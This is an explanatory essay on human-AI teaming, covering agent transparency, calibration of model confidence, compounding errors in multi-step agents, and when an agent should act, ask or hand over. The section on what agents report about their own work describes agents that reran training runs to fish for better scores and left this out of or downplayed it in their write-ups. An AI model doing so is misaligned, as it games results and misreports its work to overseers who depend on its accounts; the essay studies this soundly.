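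In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues allow an interface to skip levels. Someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, a 2025 design framework, holds that people can often infer an agent's intentions from its actions when the task is familiar, but need explicit reasons or projections when it isn't. So an officer's first report with an agent probably calls for more explanation than her twentieth.

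Chen and colleagues want transparency to improve people's decisions about when to accept an agent's advice. They do not expect it to raise trust in general. If it reveals that the agent is unreliable, trust should fall.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, with participants playing the operator of a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a fallback. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, one block with each type of display. In three missions per block, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. The table gives the rates Bhaskara reports, with the first row calculated from the reported gains.

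| What the display showed | Accepted the agent's plan when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Each block had five right plans and three wrong ones, so these rates amount to about 5.5 good decisions out of eight with the basic display, which showed only the plan, 6.4 with reasoning added, and 6.9 with uncertainty as well. Accepting every plan would have scored five, so people with the basic display did barely better than that. Stating the uncertainty made almost no difference when the agent was right, but it helped people catch the agent's mistakes. Reported workload and response time did not rise.

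Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about current agents. The agent's explanations were always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong, so participants could compare sound reasoning with facts the agent had missed. Language models' explanations may not be accurate. Mirsky and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning omitted factors that had influenced the answer, and an officer who checks such an explanation may be checking the wrong thing. The trust results are also hard to interpret. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, although it was wrong equally often with both. They may have trusted it too little with the basic display, or they may simply have liked an agent that explained itself.

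Other experiments suggest that "show more" is poor advice. Bhaskara reviewed five studies from this period, including Mercado's. In one, participants guided a convoy with an agent's help. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they saw a reason such as dense fog on the route, but the benefit disappeared when the display also gave the time of the report. The extra detail seems to have left them unsure how to interpret the warning.

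Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness directly, by pausing a simulation and asking participants what was happening. Participants understood the situation better, and were better at projecting what would happen next, when the display showed predicted outcomes as well as the system's reasoning than when it showed reasoning alone. When the display also included uncertainty, scores no longer differed reliably from those with the simpler displays. None of the studies measured whether people's mental models became more accurate, so that proposed explanation for the benefits remains largely untested. Showing the system's reasons seems worthwhile, but the value of showing more depends on the task and the display.

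People who build agents disagree about what transparency is for. In interviews for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), one builder of multi-agent systems wanted users to know a tool's capabilities and limits, while another thought of transparency mainly as a way for developers to see what information an agent had when it made a decision. Chen's model addresses a third need, that of someone supervising the work as it happens. The transport officer has this need, and a developer's log of every tool call would do little to meet it.

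### When more updating makes things worse

Theories of team awareness assume that people who keep updating one another will understand each other better. Lou and colleagues argue that this works only if the members' behaviour is bounded enough for their understandings to converge. An agent may change its plan midway, make poorly grounded claims and behave differently a month later. Repeated updates can then widen a misunderstanding.

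The premise is too strong. Human colleagues change their plans too, and teams cope if they clear up misunderstandings fast enough. Suppose the officer and her agent start with four unshared assumptions. Each exchange clears up half of the current total, and the agent's next stretch of work adds three. The total rises to 5, then 5.5, and levels off at 6. If the agent added none, it would fall to 2, then 1, and on towards zero. If the agent still added three but each exchange cleared up only a tenth, it would climb towards 30. In this simple model, open-ended behaviour alone keeps a gap open, but the gap grows large only if correction is also weak. The rest of Lou and colleagues' argument is best read as reasons why correction might be weak.

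Speed is one of them. An agent can revise its understanding of a task faster than a person can follow, so the officer may be commenting on an outline that the agent has already abandoned. Designers can largely control this problem by making the agent wait, as Johnson's team did with its scripts, although the job then takes longer.

Early choices can also restrict later ones. If the agent takes "injuries" to mean deaths, it will discard most of the useful studies, and everything it writes afterwards will be consistent with that mistake. This matters more when the work is hard to redo. Money spent on a non-refundable fare is lost, but an agent can easily repeat a literature search once somebody notices the problem.

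Noticing may be the harder part, because a plausible draft anchors the reader. Lou and colleagues cite research in which early advice from an algorithm shaped people's later reasoning and reduced their search for corrections, even when the advice was imperfect. This is the best-supported step in the argument, but the evidence concerns algorithmic advice and may not carry over to agents. A coherent ten-page draft seems likely to anchor a reader at least as firmly as a single recommendation, but that is a guess.

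A feedback loop then forms because the agent treats the officer's approval as evidence of what she wants, even though she was approving an outline that the agent had written. Each further approval makes the shared view look better supported than it is. But the loop does much damage only if the officer and agent work in isolation. Checking the council's original request or consulting a colleague who hasn't read the drafts could break it.

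Corrections can also go out of date. Suppose the officer asks for caveats about small samples and later complains that the draft is too long. The agent shortens it by cutting the caveats, while she assumes her first instruction still holds. Lou and colleagues call this "corrective obsolescence". A list of standing instructions, checked against every draft, would probably be enough in this case, but it would not help if a model update changed how the agent interpreted the list.

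The argument ends in what Lou and colleagues call "oversight decoupling", where a person knows the task's status but no longer controls how the agent makes decisions. The officer might receive five good reports while the agent gradually stops consulting studies that are hard to download, and no single report would give her a reason to object. Level 2 of Chen's model should help by exposing the agent's reasoning, but only if the stated reasoning matches how the agent actually decides.

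Each step is possible, and some are likely, but several have fairly ordinary remedies. Lou and colleagues present no new data on how often the steps combine. Their most useful proposal is to compare the person's and the agent's forecasts as well as their current understanding. They use the term "projection congruence" for the degree to which the two expect similar futures and give competing goals similar weight. The officer could try a rough version by writing down the next three steps and the likely conclusion, asking the agent for the same, and comparing the two lists. If they compared only their understanding of the work so far, she could miss that she expects a recommendation while the agent is heading for a neutral summary.

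Mirsky and colleagues suggest keeping an explicit record of the agent's assumptions about what the person believes and wants, with the evidence and uncertainty behind each one. The officer could then correct the entry "injuries means deaths" once instead of looking for its effects in every draft. Each exchange would clear up a larger share of misunderstandings, if the agent actually works from the record.

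### Teammate or tool?

Johnson and colleagues wanted robots to perform less like remotely operated tools and more like interdependent teammates. The word "teammate" is useful to designers because it draws attention to what each party needs from the other, but Ben Shneiderman argues that it misleads users about what they are getting. Klein and colleagues give him some support by describing a Basic Compact as a commitment in which people set aside their own short-term goals for the team's sake. An agent can reliably send a notice when it fails, but it is much less clear that it has committed itself to anything.

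Ten researchers tried to clarify the dispute in *Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, a conceptual paper they presented at the BritCHI conference in London in November 2026. They separate three perspectives, according to *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from RC Trust, the research centre where two of them work. The functional perspective concerns what a system does and how independently. The experiential perspective concerns how people perceive it, including whether they treat it as a colleague. The normative perspective concerns what role it should have and who stays accountable. These perspectives can give different answers for the same system. The officer's agent may do a junior researcher's work, and she may come to think of it as a junior researcher, but the council still needs a person to be accountable for a wrong figure.

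Separating these questions resolves much of the disagreement, because Johnson and colleagues are mainly talking about function and Shneiderman about users' expectations and human responsibility. They could still disagree about whether a system that does a colleague's work should also talk like one. The BritCHI researchers point out that natural conversation and unprompted suggestions may lead people to treat a system as a social partner, whatever role the organisation gives it. If so, calling the agent a "tool" will do little to change how people treat it while it still talks like a colleague, and a designer who shares Shneiderman's worry would also have to change how it interacts with them.

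The two camps agree more on what to build. For example, Shneiderman's self-adjusting camera, which the photographer can always overrule, would score well in an interdependence table.

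## Estimating how reliable the system is on a given task

To fill in an interdependence table, a designer has to know how reliably the agent does each subtask. Users need to know something similar about individual answers. Suppose an adviser at a tenants' charity asks an AI assistant about notice periods, deposits and rent arrears, and passes the answers on to people who may lose their homes. He can't check every answer, so to decide which ones to check, he needs an estimate of how likely each is to be right.

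### Calibration and discrimination

Many systems can attach a probability to each answer. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), this number should be calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. It should also have discrimination, meaning that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

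A system can be well calibrated without giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, and vice versa. An assistant that is right 72% of the time and gives every answer 72% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the adviser can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Another assistant might give 99% confidence to every right answer and 97% to every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, since none of the answers marked 97% are right, but an adviser who learned the pattern could catch every mistake.

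Mathematicians found a milder version of the second case. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. They later excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or they weren't clear true-or-false questions. On the other 87, the model's stated probabilities averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). It did better where it was more confident, solving 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75% and only 5 of the other 70. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. This measure, known as AUROC, is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking.

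So a mathematician with a limited budget could reasonably start with the problems the model rates highest, but shouldn't trust the estimates themselves. However, there were only nine successes, and they include three linked problems solved by one argument and a pair solved by another. The model also chose the problems itself. Choosing problems for their high estimates tends to select overestimates, so the gap between estimates and results might have been smaller on someone else's list.

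### Working out the calibration error

The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error. The tester sorts answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose the charity checks 100 of the assistant's answers and finds the following.

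| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The last column sums to an error of 0.07, so the assistant's confidence is off by seven percentage points on average. Its AUROC on the same answers is about 0.70.

The measured error depends on how the tester groups the answers into bands. If 14 of the 20 least confident answers had been right instead of 8, the assistant's confidence in that band would have been too low by the same 0.15, and the error would still be 0.07. But in that case, a tester who put all 100 answers into one band would compare an average confidence of 0.79 with an accuracy of 0.78 and report an error of 0.01.

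For this reason, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. It needs no bands, but it mixes calibration with discrimination, so a poor score alone won't show which is lacking.

Luck can also affect these results. A perfectly calibrated assistant would get about 11 of the 20 answers in the bottom band right, so 8 would not be very surprising. It would get about 38 right in the top band, so 34 is harder to explain by chance.

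### Calibrated over which cases?

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration more generally, always relative to some way of grouping cases. A system is calibrated for a grouping if the probability it gives in each case matches the actual frequency in that case's group.

The weakest kind of calibration puts all cases in one group, so the assistant that attaches 72% to everything passes. The strongest kind treats every case as its own group, so the system passes only if it gives the true probability for each case, which is the best any predictor could do with the same information. Ordinary confidence calibration lies in between, because it groups cases by the confidence the system gives.

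In the middle row of the table, 30 of the 40 answers marked 0.75 are right, so confidence matches accuracy overall. But suppose 20 of those answers are about deposits, with 19 right, and 20 are about arrears, with 11 right. An adviser who handles only arrears would then be relying on answers marked 0.75 that are right 55% of the time.

Finer groups are more useful but harder to check. If the adviser checks 30 arrears answers and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 10%. A group with only one case is too small to estimate an error rate. A system can also be calibrated for several groupings at once, such as confidence and topic. This is probably the realistic aim for most organisations, starting with the topics where mistakes do the most harm.

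Even a perfectly calibrated system's confidence reflects only the information it has. If a tenant mentioned a second letter from the landlord and the adviser didn't enter this into the assistant, the assistant's confidence may be right for tenants in general but wrong for this one. Nalisnick and colleagues show that information only the human has also complicates any rule for combining the human's and the system's judgments or choosing between them.

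### Getting a confidence from a language model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole answer. This takes almost no extra computation, but the companies behind many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a more basic problem: token probabilities depend on wording as well as meaning. "Two months" and "the landlord must give two months' notice" give the adviser the same information but split the probability between them. Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together.

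Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy compares the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other, and the score is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each cluster. If seven of ten answers mean two months, two mean four weeks and one means six months, the score is 0.80. Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score 2.30. The score isn't a probability, so a tester has to convert it into one before checking its calibration. The method also misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

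The third method is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model, but Wang and Zhang warn that the number may reflect a learned way of talking more than the model's actual chance of being right. Some versions ask for several candidate answers, plus "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to one, so the model can raise the probability of one answer only by lowering that of another.

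Recent comparisons mostly favour agreement-based methods for discrimination. On one dataset in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.68 for the probability of the whole answer and 0.58 for stated confidence. On another dataset, however, semantic entropy scored 0.46, which is no better than chance. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models that also take images, found that methods that compare meanings did best but needed up to 11 times as much computation, while stated confidence was again near chance. For audio models, *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that semantic entropy usually beat token-based measures, although the ranking was less stable on tests of trustworthiness. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods on four models and found that none was best overall,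 but methods that combine several signals did well in most conditions.

Stated confidence varies widely between models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the top two models have the same score to three decimal places, so the evidence for that contrast is weak. The five poor scores are better evidence that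 a capable model can still be a bad judge of its own answers.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a similar spread among newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was correct about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. If the charity switched from one model to the other, an answer marked "95% sure" would have a different chance of being correct.

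*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the effect of calibration training on a method that averages confidence over agreeing answers. A round of training cut the method's calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on the kinds of question used in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on other kinds. Tenancy law may well be one of the other kinds, where the error after training was still nearly twice as large.

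### Why models guess

Part of the overconfidence may come from the way developers grade their models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" is worth nothing, so the student should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests will tend to produce one that guesses.

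OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article on the same argument, gives an example from a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy across all questions would put o4-mini first. But of the questions each model answered, o4-mini got about a quarter right, and gpt-5-thinking-mini got nearly half right.

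Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right would lose three points on average. They want the main benchmarks to use this scoring, because a model that does well on a separate test of honesty could still do worse on all the others.

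Grading is only one cause of mistakes. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that has just finished its initial training on text will make mistakes even if the text contains none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that this work names both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but doesn't separate them by experiment. The argument also depends on how closely developers follow the benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. This fits their account, but that training also changed many other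 things about the model. The exam argument seems right about what the scoring rewards, but how much that incentive contributes to any given wrong answer is unknown.

### Fifty steps in a row

Now suppose the adviser has an agent put together a tenant's case file. The agent finds the letters, extracts the dates, works out the arrears and drafts a statement. This takes 50 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole file is right with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. For the file to have a 95% chance of being right, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

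However, errors may not be independent. If they always came together, so that a bad run went wrong at every step, 99% of the files would be right. If no run had more than one error, only 50% would be right. In all three cases a confidence of 99% at each step is perfectly calibrated, yet the chance of a correct file ranges from 50% to 99%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally and found that errors at different steps were related in real runs. An agent that misreads the start date of a tenancy will probably get several later figures wrong.

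They also tested whether agents' own confidence gave useful warning during runs of up to 50 steps. Across four models, confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run, so a single published calibration figure may describe an agent's early steps better than its late ones.

An agent that catches its own mistakes is much more likely to produce a correct file. If it fixes half of them before they affect anything else, the error rate per step falls to 0.5% and the chance of a correct file rises to 78%. If it fixes nine in ten, the chance is 95%. But an agent that rechecks its work can also change something right to something wrong. A check that fixes half the errors but introduces an error into one correct step in 200 gains almost nothing. And some errors, such as an email to the wrong landlord,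 can't be fixed by the time anyone notices.

Agents don't always fix the problems they notice, either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's own authors graded the result. The agents reviewed their drafts as they worked. According to R&D World, they identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but largely failed to address them and kept pursuing unpromising directions. The study covered only two papers, but it suggests that people shouldn't assume an agent has fixed every error it flags.

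### Right once and right every time

An assistant's benchmark score usually records how often it is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test by estimating how often a model would answer four closely related versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16. The estimates are based on six runs of each question on each of 18 models. The exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four versions, that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

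The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% on the stricter test, which required all 16 tries to be right. Small differences between models also grew on the stricter test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's tries had an independent 97.8% chance of success, it would have got all 16 right about 70% of the time. It actually did so 92% of the time, because its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking again can expose a failure on a question that the model sometimes gets right, but may not expose one that it repeats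 every time.

Failing one version of a question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. When one of the top 12 models failed any of a question's four versions, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. An adviser who tests an assistant on a deposit question should therefore change the dates, the names and the order of the facts before concluding that it can handle deposits.

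These failure rates are higher than he should expect in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Individual human testers, working without a calculator or a search engine, got 90.8% of the original versions right.

### What agents report about their own work

On a long task, the adviser may have little evidence beyond the agent's own account of what it did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which the agents' accounts were unreliable. Two agents, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method that would match a recent human-designed method they had never seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training,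 and Fable's achieved none.

The agents' write-ups made their work look better than the logs did. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score. Fable described the reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Both agents also oversold how new their methods were. Owen and Bye say the descriptions weren't directly untrue, and they can't tell how much of this was cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, somebody had to check every result, and a person who read only the write-ups would have missed the evidence in the logs.

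This was one hard task, and the agents had every incentive to appear to have solved it. An agent that succeeds has less to hide, so its reports may be more accurate. But the adviser most needs the report when he doesn't know whether the agent succeeded.

A high general capability score doesn't show that a system is reliable on a given task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks from Epoch's daily work. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

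Agents' criticisms of their own work may be more useful than their summaries. In the study of unpublished papers, agents reviewing their own drafts never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds. Because they rejected every draft, their verdicts gave no indication of when the paper was ready, even though many of their specific objections were sound. The adviser might likewise learn more by asking for the five weakest points in the case file than by asking whether the file is finished, provided he then checks those points against the letters himself.

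## Deciding when the system should act, ask or hand over

An estimate of reliability is useful to the agent as well as its user, because the agent can use it to decide whether to go ahead, ask first or leave the job alone. Suppose the secretary of an amateur choir asks an agent to arrange a concert weekend in Ghent, which means writing to the church, booking hotel rooms and buying train tickets. If the agent asks about everything, she might as well do the work herself, but without checking any details with her, it may buy forty tickets for the wrong Saturday.

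### When a question is worth the trouble

The choice between acting and asking depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that the intended action is right, the benefit *B* if it is right, the loss *L* if it is wrong, and the burden *c* of asking. *B*, *L* and *c* can all be measured in minutes of the secretary's time.

If the agent acts without asking, the result is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If it asks, and she always answers correctly, the right action follows every time and the result is worth *B* − *c*. The difference between the two is (1 − *p*)(*B* + *L*) − *c*. In other words, asking removes the chance of a mistake, and a mistake costs her the benefit she would have had as well as the loss. So the agent should act without asking when

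*p* > 1 − *c*/(*B* + *L*)

Suppose each job saves her 10 minutes and each question takes her one minute to answer. A bad draft of the letter to the church does no harm while it is unsent (*L* = 0), so the agent should write it without asking if it is more than 90% sure what she wants. A wrong hotel booking that she can cancel takes another 10 minutes of her time (*L* = 10), which raises the threshold to 95%. If the booking is non-refundable, and she would give up 190 minutes to avoid losing the money (*L* = 190), the threshold is 99.5%.

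*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how a system can choose between acting, asking and doing nothing by taking the option with the highest expected value. It illustrates the method with LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program that scanned each message the user opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and used that estimate to choose among the three options.

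LookOut only asked whether the user wanted its help. A "no" prevented an unwanted appointment but brought no other benefit, so such a question is less useful than one whose answer supplies the right action. In the refundable booking example, an agent that can only ask "Shall I book this hotel?" should do nothing if it is less than 10% sure, ask between 10% and 90%, and book above 90%. If the user can reply with the name of the right hotel, the upper limit for asking rises to 95%.

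These values also change with the situation. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. His user studies showed that people wanted more time with long messages before LookOut offered help. When LookOut couldn't identify a day with confidence, it opened the calendar at a likely week instead of guessing the day. The choir's agent has similar halfway options, such as holding the rooms without paying for them.

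### When the person misses mistakes

The secretary won't always answer correctly. She may approve rooms for the wrong Saturday because she is reading the message on a bus. Suppose she catches only a share *q* of the agent's mistakes, supplies the right action when she does, and never rejects an action that was right. Asking then removes only that share of the expected cost, so it pays only when

(1 − *p*) × *q* × (*B* + *L*) > *c*

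The table shows how sure the agent must be before acting without a question beats asking one.

| Action | She catches every mistake | She catches half | She catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsent draft (*L* = 0) | 90% | 80% | Asking never pays |
| Refundable booking (*L* = 10) | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Non-refundable booking (*L* = 190) | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

The thresholds fall from left to right because asking becomes less useful, while acting is no safer than before. This makes handing the job over an important third option for the non-refundable booking. If the agent is 90% sure and she catches half its mistakes, acting without asking leaves her 10 minutes worse off on average than booking the rooms herself, and asking leaves her 1 minute worse off. With these numbers, the agent should hand the job over when it is less than 91% sure, ask between 91% and 99%, and book by itself only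 above that. A designer who adds an approval prompt to a risky action without measuring how many mistakes the reviewer catches may be choosing the second-best option.

The share she catches probably also falls as the agent asks more often, since someone who gets thirty questions a day will read each one less carefully. The calculation also depends on an accurate *p*. An agent as overconfident as GPT-5.6 Sol, 98% sure but 82% right, would make the refundable booking without asking. With an 82% chance of being right, booking without asking saves her 6.4 minutes on average, compared with 9 if the agent asks and she answers correctly.

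### Choosing what to ask

An agent can usually ask several questions, some more valuable than others. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule from decision theory to choose among them. The value of a question is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the value of the best action now. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result. If no result is positive, it acts without asking.

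Suppose there is a 60% chance that the choir wants the central hotel and a 40% chance that it wants the cheap one. A correct draft of the booking saves 10 minutes, and a wrong one saves nothing but does no harm. Choosing the central hotel without asking therefore saves 6 minutes on average. Asking which hotel the choir wants raises this to 10, and the 4 minutes gained outweigh the 1 minute it takes to ask. If both hotels serve breakfast, asking whether the singers want it gains nothing, because no answer would change the booking.

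Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these values by assigning probabilities to what the user might want and simulating the answers to each candidate question. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on an animal guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight selection and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the alternatives included confidence thresholds tuned for each task and penalty for asking. It needed no such tuning because it takes the stakes into account. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal, so in one example the agent kept asking about symptoms for several rounds after a fixed threshold would have stopped it.

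The method did worse when the penalty for asking a question was higher. In one series of runs with Gemini, it scored 1.36 points more than the best alternative when each question lost it 0.05 points, but 0.90 points less when the penalty was 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0. It must have overestimated how much its questions would help, perhaps because the models' probabilities for diseases were less well calibrated than those for animals. The researchers also supplied the candidate questions, so the experiments show little about whether an agent can think of good ones.

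### Assistance, combination and delegation

An agent that asks the user a question stays in charge of the job. Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish three broader ways for people and models to share decisions. In *assistance*, the person decides after seeing the model's output, as when a radiologist consults software about a scan. In *combination*, the person and the model each judge the case and a formula merges their answers. Astronomers have identified supernovae by merging volunteers' classifications with a neural network's. In *delegation*, a rule sends each case to the model or to the person. Online platforms do this when software removes obviously prohibited posts and passes the doubtful ones to moderators.

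Delegation promises to save the most labour because it is the only workflow that spares the person from looking at every case. Nalisnick and colleagues ask how well each workflow preserves what the person and the system know, assuming that both are calibrated for some way of grouping the cases.

For assistance, they only review earlier results. Peng and colleagues showed that any fixed rule for choosing between two calibrated sources of advice will sometimes do worse than the weaker source, unless it essentially always follows the same one. A result by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez helps explain why better calibrated confidence has not reliably improved people's decisions. A person may have information that the model lacks, so the model's confidence also needs to be calibrated within groups of cases defined by the person's own confidence.

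### Combining two judgments

Suppose a model and a doctor each judge whether a mole is harmless (A) or needs a biopsy (B). From the photograph, the model gives A a probability of 0.70. The doctor says B. Her past record shows that she says B for 20% of harmless moles and 90% of those that need a biopsy. Bayes' rule weighs each possibility by how often she would say B if it were true:

P(A) = (0.70 × 0.20) ÷ (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.14 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.34

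The mole now probably needs a biopsy. If the model had started with a 0.95 probability that the mole was harmless, the same answer would have lowered it only to 0.81.

This method, proposed by Kerrigan and colleagues in 2021, needs only the model's probabilities and a table of the doctor's past answers. But it assumes that, for moles of the same kind, her answer is unrelated to the model's. If the same shadow in a photograph misleads them both, the formula counts one piece of evidence twice. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case where the model already extracts everything the photograph can reveal, 0.70 is the best possible probability, and adding an informative human answer based on the same photograph makes the result worse calibrated.

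One study combined a model's predictions with human judgments. In data from 145 people who had classified everyday images, adjusting the model until it was as well calibrated as possible never produced the best combined predictions. In a second test, with skin-lesion images and simulated doctors, the best calibrated model did give the best combination when the "doctor" saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, and the model saw only the image. So merging judgments works best when the two parties have different information.

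Their theorems also show that, under fairly general conditions, the combined prediction stays calibrated for the model's groups of cases but not for the person's. The doctor may be almost certain about one patient and barely decided about another, but the formula receives the same "B" for both, and the table of past answers averages over the difference. In a simulation, the combination had no calibration error for the model's groups and an error of 9 to 14 percentage points for the person's. Collecting several independent judgments per case would help, as would training the model to be calibrated for the person's groups too, but both make the system more expensive.

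### Handing over a case

Delegation needs a rule for who handles each case, and researchers call training such a rule *learning to defer*. If all mistakes are equally bad and we ignore the person's time, the best rule is to hand over a case when the person is more likely to be right than the model's highest confidence. A model that gives its top diagnosis a probability of 0.70 should pass the mole to the doctor if she is right about similar moles 83% of the time. If its highest probability is 0.60 and she would be right only 55% of the time, it should keep the case. A fixed cut-off on the model's confidence that hands over the first case would wrongly hand over the second too, because it ignores how hard each case is for her.

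If *h* is her chance of being right and *m* is the model's, handing over is worthwhile when (*h* − *m*)(*B* + *L*) exceeds the value of her time. If *h* is 1, this is the same condition as for asking the choir secretary.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a handover rule built on calibrated estimates makes the fewest possible mistakes only if it can separate the cases where the person is better from those where the model is. The more the person's expertise varies between similar cases, the more detailed the rule's estimates of it must be. In the extreme case, the rule would contain much of what the person knows, and the team might no longer need them.

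A rule for handing cases to a doctor can't be perfect when she has relevant knowledge that the system lacks. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of photograph. In half of these cases the doctor has known the patient for years and is right 99% of the time, and in the other half the patient is new and she is right 55% of the time. Because the rule is based only on the photograph, it can use only her average of 77%, so it assigns every case to the model and the team gets 80% right. Sending her only the patients she knows would raise this to 89.5%, but the photographs don't show which patients those are, so more training data of the same kind would not help.

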